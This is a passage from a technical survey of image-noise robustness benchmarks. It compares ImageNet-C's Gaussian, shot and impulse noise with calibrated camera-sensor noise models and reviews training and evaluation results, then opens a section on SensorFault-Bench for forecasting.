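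- Impulse: y = 0 with probability p/2, y = 1 with probability p/2, otherwise y = x

"Clip" moves any value outside the range to the nearer end. The parameters below come from YAMLE, a machine-learning library that adapts the original code. The last three columns give the root-mean-square error of a mid-grey value (x = 0.5) before clipping. This error is σ for Gaussian noise, √(0.5/c) for shot noise and 0.5√p for impulse noise.

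| Severity | Gaussian σ | Shot c | Impulse p | Gaussian error | Shot error | Impulse error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 60 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 25 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 12 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

The noise is extreme at the upper severities. In shot noise with c = 3, a white pixel receives three counts on average, and after clipping only four brightness levels remain: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. About 5% of white values turn black. Impulse noise at severity 5 replaces 27% of the values and, because it is applied to the three colour channels independently, alters up to 61% of the pixels.

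Clipping also biases the Gaussian noise. A black pixel cannot become darker, so clipping removes the negative errors and leaves the positive ones. At severity 5, black pixels brighten by 0.15 on average and white pixels darken by the same amount. The stored image therefore has systematically lower contrast as well as noise, even though the noise had zero mean before clipping. Shot noise, by contrast, does not change black pixels.

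Because the size of the error depends on brightness, the same severity can mean different amounts of noise in different datasets. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2019) reports signal-to-noise ratios, where a lower number means a noisier image. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, severity 1 gave 11.2 for impulse noise, 13.2 for Gaussian noise and 14.2 for shot noise. The formulas predict this order for dark images, with errors of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06 at x = 0.25. On PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, the same Gaussian noise gave 18.6, presumably because those pictures are brighter.

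For images of 32 by 32 pixels, YAMLE uses Gaussian noise with σ from 0.04 to 0.10, so its severity 5 is weaker than severity 2 on a full-sized photograph. This milder scale is reasonable because a network has fewer pixels over which to average out the noise in a small image.

Recent papers end the severity scale at different levels. *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object. It found that the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, fell visibly from severity 3 onward under Gaussian noise and from severity 4 onward under shot noise. *ConwayNet* adds four stronger levels, up to σ = 1.20 for Gaussian noise, where about two thirds of mid-grey values become pure black or full brightness.

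### Two scores that can disagree

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012. Let E(f, c, s) be the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

with both sums running over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

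A model with few errors on clean images starts with an advantage, which the relative corruption error removes by subtracting the clean error at every severity:

Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

The two scores can rank models differently. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are smaller and larger versions of the same network design. The figures below are for pixelated images, in per cent, with approximate error rates calculated from the paper's published ratios.

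| | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 43.5 | 30.2 | 23.9 |
| Error on pixelated images | 71.8 | 57.7 | 55.3 |
| Increase | 28.3 | 27.5 | 31.4 |
| Corruption error | 100 | 80 | 77 |
| Relative corruption error | 100 | 97 | 111 |

ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on pixelated images, so its corruption error is lower, but it loses more of its clean accuracy, so its relative corruption error is higher. The same reversal appears in the averages over all 15 corruptions, where ResNet-50 has the better mCE (76.7 against 84.7) but the worse relative mCE (105.0 against 103.9). The relative score helps show whether a new design resists corruption better or just classifies better in general.

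All six later networks in the main comparison had a relative mCE above 100, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. Some other designs did improve robustness. ResNeXt-50 had a relative mCE of 88.6, with a clean error close to ResNet-50's.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors also weights the corruptions differently. AlexNet misclassified 92.3% of images with impulse noise and 56.5% of brightened ones, so an extra percentage point of error on brightened images adds 1.6 times as much to the mCE as one on images with impulse noise. In the relative score the ratio is 3.8, because brightness raised AlexNet's error by only 13 points. The three noise corruptions therefore count for less than their number suggests.

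The noise corruptions are also largely redundant. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines two corruptions as overlapping when models' robustness to one correlates with their robustness to the other, and argues that benchmark designers should take such overlaps into account. In the original ImageNet-C results, no network's corruption errors for Gaussian, shot and impulse noise differ by more than six points. The choice among these three formulas therefore made little difference for ordinary photographs and ordinarily trained networks. All three treat pixels independently, so these results are not evidence about noise with a spatial pattern.

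mCE scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers process the images in the same way. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different versions of the test, and it reports the plain average error beside the mCE. For example, the benchmark's leaderboard lists a noise-training method called Patch Uniform at 74.3 and the standard ResNet-50 at 76.7. But according to the project's description, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the method's developers started from a ResNet-50 that scored 80.6. Their improvement was therefore 6.3 points, rather than the 2.4-point difference on the leaderboard.

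### Training on noise

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that applying a standard denoising filter before classification made ResNet-50 perform worse on the full benchmark, raising its mCE from 76.7 to 82.1. They suggest that the filter erased fine detail from images with corruptions other than noise.

Training on noisy images worked much better. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. Of the noise strengths they tried, the best was σ = 0.5, which is stronger than any level in the test. Because Gaussian noise is also one of the test corruptions, they put the resulting scores in brackets and also reported accuracy without the noise group. The last column shows accuracy on the noise group alone, calculated from their two averages.

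| Training method | All 15 corruptions | 12 without noise | 3 noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2% | 42.3% | about 27% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 49.4% | 47.1% | about 59% |
| Gaussian noise at the five test strengths | 49.2% | 45.2% | about 65% |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 50.4% | about 40% |

Training with σ = 0.5 raised the overall score by 10.2 points, and about three fifths of that gain came from the three noise corruptions. Accuracy on the other twelve corruptions rose by 4.8 points, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.2. The improvement was larger than earlier studies had suggested. Rusak and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the choice of σ and to keeping half of the training images clean.

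Noise training scores higher than AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image, on the full set of corruptions, but lower when the noise group is excluded. There is a similar but smaller tradeoff in training at exactly the five test strengths, which gave higher accuracy on noise than noise training that did not match them, but helped less with the other corruptions. The overall averages of these two models are nearly equal, so the average alone does not show the difference.

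Rusak and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian formula with a small network that learns to generate the noise that most harms the classifier's performance. The two networks train against each other, with the magnitude of the noise held fixed. When the noise was independent for each pixel, accuracy rose to 51.1% overall and 47.7% with the noise corruptions excluded. A second version, in which the noise was partly correlated between neighbouring pixels, did slightly worse on average but better on snow, which also forms small connected patches. The method was still less accurate than others on motion and zoom blur.

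### Corruptions unlike the training data

Excluding the test corruptions from training may not be enough if the training distortions resemble them. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) show this in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* with a small experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images. They trained networks on images overlaid with shifted or otherwise altered copies of themselves, but not on blurred images, and then tested them on motion blur. The networks trained with geometric changes did much better than the standard network, because overlaid shifted copies look blurred, while those trained with only colour changes did no better than the standard network.

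To measure such similarity, they pass images through a trained network before and after a transformation t, and average the change in the network's last hidden layer. This gives a list of numbers f(t) that describes the transformation. The distance from a training scheme to a test corruption is

d = min ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

where the average runs over random draws c of the corruption, and the minimum over a large sample of transformations a from the training scheme. The formula uses the closest training transformation instead of the typical one because a network needs few relevant examples. When the training distortions were a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

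Mintun and colleagues computed this distance for 512 training schemes, one for each subset of nine basic image changes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and test error was above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, so the measure does not capture every kind of resemblance.

They next built a second test set, ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"), to measure how much of the gains remained without the resemblance. They selected the 10 corruptions least similar to ImageNet-C from 30 new ones, before looking at any of the methods under test. They set the severities so that a normally trained network performed about equally well on both sets.

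| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment (colour and geometric changes) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Rusak and colleagues' learned noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
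| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth. Patch Gaussian's remaining gain comes largely from one corruption that scatters dark pixels over the image and resembles impulse noise. When that corruption and a checkerboard pattern are excluded, Patch Gaussian's error was 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for standard training.

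Mintun and colleagues checked whether the new set is simply harder by testing five networks whose robustness does not come mainly from distorted training images. Error did not consistently increase, and some of these networks did better on the new set. The learned-noise and DeepAugment rows are less reliable than the others because other groups trained those networks, using different settings.

The four extra corruptions that ImageNet-C provides for tuning are less useful for the same reason, since speckle noise is close to shot noise and Gaussian blur is close to defocus blur. Mintun and colleagues propose splitting the corruptions into dissimilar groups for tuning and testing, as one does with images. They argue that a benchmark with 15 corruptions is a very small dataset from which to generalize. Researchers still rely heavily on distorted training images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026)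 calls this a dominant direction and says that it consistently improves robustness. The improvement on ImageNet-C is well documented, but the size of the improvement on unfamiliar corruptions varies widely between methods.

### JPEG compression and the case for fixed files

Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge that the stored ImageNet-C images are lightly JPEG-compressed. JPEG encodes an image in small blocks and discards fine detail, so the added noise is no longer independent from pixel to pixel. As noted earlier, this compression removed most of one noise-trained network's lead on Gaussian noise.

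Ford and colleagues found that, under the strongest Gaussian noise, this network classified 57% of images correctly when they added the noise in memory and 10% when they used the stored files. Switching to the stored files also cut its lead over the standard network, averaged over severities, from 28.8 points to 4.5 on shot noise and from 28.4 to 3.0 on impulse noise. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions of an image. The network had learned to handle the noise as the formula produces it, but did poorly on a slightly altered form, so such training may not carry over to a real camera.

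Rusak and colleagues also used the stored files, but their noise-trained network still led by about 32 points on the noise group, so compression does not always cancel the benefit of noise training. The two teams used different networks, noise strengths and shares of clean images during training. Neither paper shows which of these differences mattered.

The benchmark's designers strongly prefer the stored JPEGs to corruptions computed in memory, so that evaluation is "deterministic and consistent", according to the project description reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. Their paper adds that a standard dataset should prevent researchers from changing the target or picking favourable results.

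Changes in other copies of the code support the first point, as the revisions to TensorFlow's version do. YAMLE's copy uses different software for motion blur, and its frosted-glass blur moves the pixels all at once instead of one after another. Its frost function stops with an error for any image larger than 64 pixels.

The designers released CIFAR-10-C, the 32-pixel version, without compression, unlike ImageNet-C. Storage is a likely reason. At the standard size of 224 by 224 pixels, the 75 copies of the ImageNet validation set would take about 560 gigabytes uncompressed, while the 75 copies of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images take about 2.3 gigabytes. Lossless compression would save little, because random noise is hard to compress.

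### Other images and other tasks

Mu and Gilmer adapted the idea to handwritten digits in MNIST-C. They modified seven ImageNet-C corruptions for small greyscale images and added eight that suit pen strokes on a plain background, such as rotation, shearing and superimposed dotted lines. Each corruption has one severity level instead of five, and a simple network replaces AlexNet as the reference for the relative score.

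The type of noise matters more on these images than on photographs. One of the adversarially trained networks classified 98.05% of digits correctly under shot noise but only 57.47% under impulse noise. The plain network scored 98.26% and 95.20%, so a test with only shot noise would have made the two look about equally robust. Shot noise probably does less harm because most of a digit image is black and the shot-noise formula leaves black pixels unchanged, whereas impulse noise scatters white dots over the background.

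When a task involves locations, some corruptions change the correct answer. In 2019 Michaelis and colleagues applied the ImageNet-C scheme to three object detection datasets, on which models must draw a box around each object. The original boxes remain valid after noise is added because the objects stay in place, but warping the image moves them. *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting benchmark, marks the corruptions that require the evaluator to move the labelled head positions along with the pixels.

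Other designers changed the noise to suit the instrument. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, which tests models that label every pixel of a scene, adds a noise model with separate brightness and colour components. MedMNIST-C, released by Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig in 2024, covers small medical images and selects corruptions for each imaging method, since a microscope and an ultrasound scanner produce different artefacts. *CrowdCC* includes stuck pixels and faint stripes along the sensor's rows and columns, which are closer to the sensor faults in industrial benchmarks than to anything in ImageNet-C.

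*CrowdCC* also uses much weaker noise than ImageNet-C. Its Gaussian noise has σ = 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05 at its three severities, while ImageNet-C's starts at 0.08. A crowd counter has to find heads that may be only a few pixels wide, and strong noise would hide them from people too.

Recent networks can still differ widely under Gaussian noise. *uTHCD-C* (2026) tests classifiers of handwritten Tamil characters and uses VGG16-BN, a network from the mid-2010s, as its reference instead of AlexNet. The following accuracies are for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30, which is about σ = 0.12, or severity 2 in ImageNet-C, if pixels are on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

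| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 97.82% | 97.81% |
| EfficientNet | 97.77% | 84.69% |
| RegNet | 97.73% | 68.35% |

On clean images, the three networks were within 0.1 percentage points of one another. Under Gaussian noise, ConvNeXt's error rate barely changed, while RegNet's rose about 14-fold, from 2.27% to 31.65%. The accuracy of two smaller networks, ShuffleNet and MnasNet, fell to 11.16% and 0.66%. Every network had low accuracy under impulse noise, so ConvNeXt's resistance to Gaussian noise did not extend to isolated extreme values.

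## Camera noise: simple formulas compared with measured noise

ImageNet-C adds noise to finished photographs. In a real camera, most of the noise enters earlier, in the sensor and its electronics, and the camera's software then alters it when processing the image. Recorded noise therefore differs from the benchmark's formulas in how its size varies with brightness and in how strongly errors in neighbouring pixels are correlated. Researchers have measured how these differences affect models' scores, mostly for denoisers (models that remove noise from images) and more recently for models that recognise objects.

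### From light to raw values

In *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising*, Wei, Fu and colleagues (2020) describe how noise enters at each stage of a camera sensor. During the exposure, light frees electrons in each pixel. Photons arrive at random, so the electron count follows a Poisson distribution even in a perfect sensor. This variation is called shot noise. Circuits then turn the charge into a voltage and amplify it, adding read noise whether or not any light falls on the sensor. Finally, a converter produces the raw image by rounding each voltage to a whole number, one of 16,384 in a 14-bit file. If the rounding step is q, the rounding error is spread evenly between −q/2 and q/2.

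Some of the electronic noise has a spatial pattern. Row noise shifts all the pixels in a row together and leaves horizontal stripes. Fixed-pattern noise repeats from picture to picture at the same settings. In *Physics-guided Noise Neural Proxy for Practical Low-light Raw Image Denoising*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023) separate these parts using dark frames, pictures taken with no light reaching the sensor. They average many dark frames to get the fixed pattern, subtract it, and then estimate the stripes from the mean of each row and column. The remaining noise is independent from pixel to pixel. An evaluator who draws a separate random value for every pixel imitates only this remaining noise.

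Even that part is not quite Gaussian, because extreme values are too common. In one example from Wei and colleagues, a long-tailed distribution fitted the read noise with an R² of 0.972, compared with 0.886 for a Gaussian (1 would be a perfect fit).

### The Poisson-Gaussian model

The usual simplification keeps only shot noise and Gaussian read noise. Let x be the true raw value of a pixel, scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is the brightest value the sensor can record. The recorded value is

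y = a·k + n, with k drawn from Poisson(x/a) and n from N(0, b)

Here k is the number of electrons and a is the raw value of one electron. The count has variance x/a, and multiplying it by a multiplies the variance by a², so shot noise contributes a²·x/a = ax. Read noise adds b:

variance = a·x + b

Suppose a is 0.0004, so full brightness is 2,500 electrons. Suppose also that the read noise has a standard deviation of 0.002, or five electrons, so b is 0.000004.

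| | Dark pixel | Bright pixel |
|---|---|---|
| True raw value x | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Electrons | 25 | 1,600 |
| Shot-noise variance, a·x | 0.000004 | 0.000256 |
| Read-noise variance, b | 0.000004 | 0.000004 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0028 | 0.0161 |
| Standard deviation relative to x | 28% | 2.5% |

Read noise makes up half of the variance in the dark pixel and less than 2% in the bright one, so errors in the read-noise model matter mainly in low light.

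To find a and b for a camera, a researcher photographs an evenly lit blank surface at many exposure times and plots the variance of the pixel values against their mean. The slope of the line is a and its intercept is b. In *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, Bhatt and Kaiser (2025) did this for two Sony cameras and for the main and telephoto cameras of an iPhone 11 Pro. They repeated it at each ISO setting, which controls how strongly the camera amplifies the signal.

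On the iPhone, *a* stopped rising at high ISO settings, which is physically implausible because the amplification was still increasing. Photographs of textured scenes at the same settings showed noise that was missing from the blank ones. Bhatt and Kaiser concluded that the phone smooths uniform areas even in its raw files, and they used the textured photographs to correct *a*.

### From raw values to a finished picture

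Each pixel of a typical sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so the camera estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. Suppose it fills in a missing green value with the average of four green neighbours, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ. The noise in the estimate has a standard deviation of σ/2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the noise in each neighbour, so noise that was independent on the sensor forms small patches in the image.

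Colour correction spreads errors between colours. If the camera computes the finished red as 1.5R − 0.5G and the finished green as 1.5G − 0.5R, and the raw values R and G carry independent noise of equal size, the errors in the finished red and green have a correlation of −0.6. Built-in denoising then averages similar neighbouring pixels, which weakens the noise but makes it blotchier, and JPEG compression discards some of the noise's fine detail. In ImageNet-C's formulas, by contrast, the noise is independent for every pixel and colour.

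The tone curve, which brightens shadows so that the picture looks natural, changes how noise depends on brightness. A simple curve that turns a raw value x into x^(1/2.2) moves the dark pixel in the example to 0.12 and the bright one to 0.82. It also multiplies small errors by its slope, which is 5.6 at the dark pixel and 0.58 at the bright one. The standard deviations become about 0.016 and 0.009, so the dark pixel now has the larger error.

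Gaussian noise of constant width would give both pixels the same error. ImageNet-C's shot noise would give the bright pixel about 2.6 times the error of the dark one, because the formula treats brightness in the processed image as a photon count. In this example, shot noise is further from the real pattern than constant Gaussian noise, even though its formula looks more physical.

The remedy is to add noise at the stage where it arises. Drenkow and colleagues distinguish the sensor from a later rendering step that includes compression. *RAW-Bench*, the benchmark in *RAW-Adapter* (2025), applies its corruptions to raw images because earlier benchmarks mostly used processed ones. In *NTIRE 2025 the 2nd Restore Any Image Model (RAIM) in the Wild* (2025), an image restoration competition, the organisers added calibrated sensor noise and lens blur to raw images. In one track, they then ran the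 images through a flagship phone's processing software, which gives the noise realistic correlations without requiring a formula for them.

### Testing a denoiser on synthetic noise

Bhatt and Kaiser tested how much a denoiser's scores on synthetic noise differ from its scores on real noise. They used NAFNet, already trained on photographs from other phones, without changing it. They ran it on the same scenes with real noise, with Poisson-Gaussian noise based on the profile that the phone's maker or Adobe supplies for raw files, and with noise from their own calibrated models. The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels (dB). Higher is better, and an increase of 10 dB means a tenfold reduction in mean squared error.

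| Camera | Real noise | Supplied profile | Calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 11 Pro, main | 25.91 | 31.24 | 27.80 |
| iPhone 11 Pro, telephoto | 27.48 | 31.21 | 29.21 |
| Sony RX100 IV | 32.57 | 32.93 | 32.86 |
| Sony A7R III | 36.59 | 37.95 | 37.90 |

Every synthetic test made the denoiser look better than it was. For the iPhone's main camera, the test with the supplied profile understated the mean squared error by a factor of about 3.4 (a gap of 5.33 dB), and the test with the calibrated model understated it by a factor of about 1.5. Calibration made little difference for the Sony cameras, because Adobe's profiles were already close to the measured noise.

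The comparison probably favours the calibrated iPhone models somewhat, because Bhatt and Kaiser tuned them on the same photographs that the test patches came from. Part of the remaining gap may come from tiny camera movements between two real photographs, which count as error even though they aren't noise. A synthetic noisy image has no such error because it lines up exactly with its clean version.

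### Training on synthetic noise

Most other experiments on camera noise test which noise is best for training a denoiser. Wei and colleagues trained the same network on different kinds of noise and tested it on real raw photographs taken in very low light with a Sony camera. The columns show how many times longer the clean reference photograph was exposed than the noisy one, and the scores are in dB.

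| Training data | 100 times | 300 times |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise of constant width | 36.10 | 30.99 |
| Poisson-Gaussian noise | 38.31 | 33.37 |
| Poisson noise and long-tailed read noise | 39.10 | 35.69 |
| The same with row noise and rounding | 39.27 | 36.30 |
| Real pairs of noisy and clean photographs | 38.60 | 36.29 |

Training with noise from the full model beat training with constant Gaussian noise, and its lead grew from 3.2 dB to 5.3 dB as the light became weaker. It also did at least as well as training on real pairs, which are expensive to collect.

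At normal exposures, a noise formula's parameter values can matter far more than its form. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising*, trained denoisers for a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone. Denoisers trained with Poisson-Gaussian noise scored 34.64 dB using the phone's stored parameters and 45.38 dB using calibrated ones. Switching to Wei and colleagues' fuller model raised the score by only 0.01 dB. The form mattered more in very low light. On a Nikon camera at an exposure ratio of 200, denoisers scored 39.19 dB when trained with the calibrated Poisson-Gaussian model, 39.99 dB with the fuller model, and 40.35 dB with noise from recorded dark frames.

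Zhang and colleagues also found that the spatial arrangement of the noise affects denoising results. For a Sony camera at a ratio of 100, the denoiser scored 45.71 dB when they sampled dark-frame pixels one at a time, and 47.13 dB when they sampled whole patches aligned with the sensor's colour filters. Both methods used the same recordings, but only the aligned patches preserved the noise's spatial pattern.

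*Learning to See in the Extremely Dark* (2025) adds recorded dark frames to calibrated Poisson and Gaussian noise because those two distributions are not enough in extreme darkness. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AIM 2025 Challenge on Real-World RAW Image Denoising*, gave competitors the calibrated gains of four cameras and 50 dark frames for each camera and ISO setting. They asked the teams to synthesize training noise and tested the denoisers on real low-light photographs. On the validation set, the best listed denoiser raised the noisy images' score from 20.3 dB to 42.9 dB. Noise synthesized this way can evidently train a good denoiser, but the competition had no simple-noise baseline to show how much the calibration contributed.

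The most accurate simulated noise is not necessarily the best for training. In *Enhancement of 3D Camera Synthetic Training Data with Noise Models*, Osvaldová, Gajdošech and colleagues (2024) studied cameras that record the distance to each point in a scene. They repeatedly scanned a flat card at various distances and angles, and measured the error in distance (axial noise) and the sideways error in position (lateral noise). For the MotionCam-3D camera, their fitted formula gives axial noise of about 0.05 mm at 1 metre and 0.44 mm at 1.5 metres when the card faces the camera. The size of the noise depends on what the sensor is measuring, as it does with light.

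Osvaldová and colleagues then trained networks to pick out a figurine in MotionCam-3D scans, using 180 computer-generated scans and 10 real ones. For each network, they added a different amount of noise to the computer-generated scans, starting at none and rising in steps of a quarter of the measured level. The network trained with 1.25 times the measured noise did best on 25 real test scans. They suggest that the extra noise stood in for kinds of noise they had not modelled.

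Performance had a second peak at twice the measured noise level and was weakest overall at 1.75 times. Noise strength alone does not easily explain this pattern, and with so few test scans, chance in training or testing may have contributed. More noise helped with distant scans, where the real noise is stronger, but networks trained with a lot of noise lost fine detail in close scans. The value of 1.25 is therefore a training setting for one small task, and robustness tests should not use it as a realistic severity.

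### Testing object detectors on real and synthetic noise

A robustness test needs synthetic noise that gives a model about the same score as real noise. In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) checked this for a network that detects people in raw photographs. They darkened images of well-lit people to match real low-light photographs of people who appeared at a similar size. Their noise-aware method removes electrons at random, so the darker image has the shot noise of a real one. A naive method divides every pixel value by the same factor, which shrinks the noise along with the signal. Both methods also adjust the gain (amplification) to match the real low-light photograph.

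The table shows mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how accurately a model finds people and places boxes around them. Each figure is the average of three runs with 500 people each, shown with the standard deviation between runs.

| Test images | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Real low-light images | 0.30 ± 0.02 |
| Noise-aware darkening | 0.31 ± 0.01 |
| Naive darkening | 0.33 ± 0.01 |
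| Naive darkening without gain adjustment | 0.26 ± 0.01 |

Naive darkening overstated the detector's score by about a tenth. The noise-aware result falls within the spread of the real results, although three runs are too few to rule out a small difference. Leaving out the gain adjustment lowered the score by 0.07, more than the 0.02 difference between the two treatments of noise. A realistic noise formula is therefore of limited use if the simulated camera settings are wrong.

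When Pais and colleagues required more accurate boxes, the gap between real and noise-aware images widened, with scores of 0.24 and 0.29 respectively. They point out that the labels, rather than the noise, may explain this, since people draw boxes less accurately on dark photographs and the synthetic images keep the boxes drawn on well-lit ones.

In the same study, the detector's score on real photographs hardly changed with the amount of light, but the people and the camera settings also differed between light levels. Pais and colleagues therefore synthetically darkened images of the same 500 people to more than two dozen levels. With the gain fixed, the score fell from about 0.30 in good light to 0.10 at an average of 14 electrons per pixel, and to zero at 3. With the gain adjusted, it was still 0.26 at 14 electrons, so most of the failure came from the fixed gain, not the shot noise.

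### Photographing the test set again

A benchmark can also avoid noise formulas by recording its test images with a real camera. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the room lights on and off. They varied the ISO setting, shutter speed and aperture, and the resulting 202,000 pictures form ImageNet-ES.

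They also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on several kinds of training images and measured its accuracy on three test sets.

| Training images | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped, resized and flipped | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With digital distortions, including AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half replaced by recaptured images | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
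| Both | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

The digital distortions added 6.4 points on ImageNet-C but nothing on ImageNet-ES. A gain on ImageNet-C may therefore not mean general robustness to camera variation, but this result does not show that the noise formulas are at fault. ImageNet-ES includes very dark and very bright pictures, so its scores depend on exposure as well as noise. Training on recaptured images probably helped partly because they came from the same equipment as the test images.

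In the same study, however, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment scored 61.4% across the manual camera settings, while a standard one scored 50.2%. The first network had also trained on a larger version of ImageNet, so the distortions used in training may not explain its higher score.

A screen gives off light, but most real objects reflect it. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) therefore introduced ImageNet-ES-Diverse, a set of 192,000 pictures of printed photographs under a wider range of lighting. The paper used it to test Lens, a method that chooses the camera's exposure based on the classifier's confidence.

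In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) printed 20 of the same source images and photographed them with a different camera, using two print sizes and different zoom levels. The accuracies below are averages over 12 classifier configurations.

| Set-up | Automatic exposure | Lens |
|---|---|---|
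| ImageNet-ES-Diverse | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% |

Lens led by more than 20 points on the original benchmark but was slightly behind automatic exposure in all four new set-ups. Automatic exposure also led in a pilot with four physical objects, by 62.5% to 51.4%. The samples are small, and Yuan and colleagues could not separate the effects of print quality, exposure metering, lighting and camera. Even so, the larger print alone raised accuracy under automatic exposure by 32 points in the wide view. A recaptured benchmark contains real sensor noise, but its score also depends on the printing and photography, so its designers need to document both as carefully as they would a noise formula.

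### The case for simple noise

Gaussian noise of constant width is set by a single number, σ, and can be regenerated by anyone without a camera. Raising σ strengthens the noise without changing the scene, focus or exposure, whereas photographing the scene again at a higher ISO also brightens the picture unless another setting compensates. Simple noise is therefore a reasonable way to test whether a classifier relies on fine pixel detail, or to compare two networks under the same controlled disturbance.

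Calibration takes much more work than using a simple formula. Bhatt and Kaiser photographed a blank poster outdoors on clear days, using a tripod and remote control, and then recorded dark frames with the cameras inside sealed boxes. Their models apply only to the four cameras they used, and a software update could change how the iPhone processes its raw files. Calibration is not possible for ImageNet, because its photographs come from many different cameras and lack raw files.

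The weakness of simple noise is that σ does not correspond to a camera setting. In the worked example, no single σ fits both pixels of the finished picture, and ImageNet-C's mildest Gaussian noise, with a σ of 0.08, is five times the larger of the two pixels' errors. To predict how a model will perform at ISO 3200, an evaluator needs raw images and at least calibrated values of a and b. For very low light, recorded dark frames can supply the stripes and extreme values that the Poisson-Gaussian formula leaves out. Zhang and colleagues needed only ten dark frames for each ISO setting.

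## SensorFault-Bench: simulated sensor faults in forecasting

Windmann and colleagues released SensorFault-Bench in May 2026. It applies eight simulated faults to four real datasets and measures how much worse forecasting models perform. *Quantifying Robustness* (Windmann, Steude and colleagues, 2025) had already tested forecasters under disturbances of adjustable severity. Industrial datasets combine many kinds of sensor, and researchers who download them usually cannot test the instruments, so they have to decide which faults to simulate and how strong to make them. Windmann and colleagues repeated the SensorFault-Bench tests with other random draws, severities and fault definitions, so readers can check how much the results depend on those choices.

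### Datasets and faults

Each model receives the last 96 hourly readings from every channel and predicts future readings.

| Dataset | Source | Input channels | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Air Tiantan | air-quality station | 12 | fine particles (PM2.5), next 6 hours |
| Penmanshiel WT08 | wind turbine | 65 | power output, next 6 hours |
| ETTh1 | electricity transformer | 7 | all 7 channels, next 96 hours |
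| Traffic | freeway lane sensors | 862 | all 862 channels, next 96 hours |

The first 60% of each record is for training, the next 20% for choosing between models and the last 20% for testing. The clean data already contain some filled-in values, because Windmann and colleagues filled gaps in the air-quality and turbine records by repeating the last valid reading. Gaps in the PM2.5 record lasted up to 24 hours. Filled values make up 1.34% of the PM2.5 values that models must predict in the test, and 0.22% of the power values.

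The eight faults fall into three classes. The sizes below are the strongest settings, in standard deviations (SD) of the channel's training data.

| Class | Fault | Effect at the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Drift | adds 0.75 SD to the whole history |
| Value | Attenuation | multiplies the standardized readings by 0.25 |
| Value | Noise | adds Gaussian noise of 1 SD |
| Value | Spike | adds 7.5 SD to one reading |
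| Timing | TimeStretch | slows half of the history to a fifth of its speed |
| Timing | TimeCompress | speeds up half of the history tenfold |
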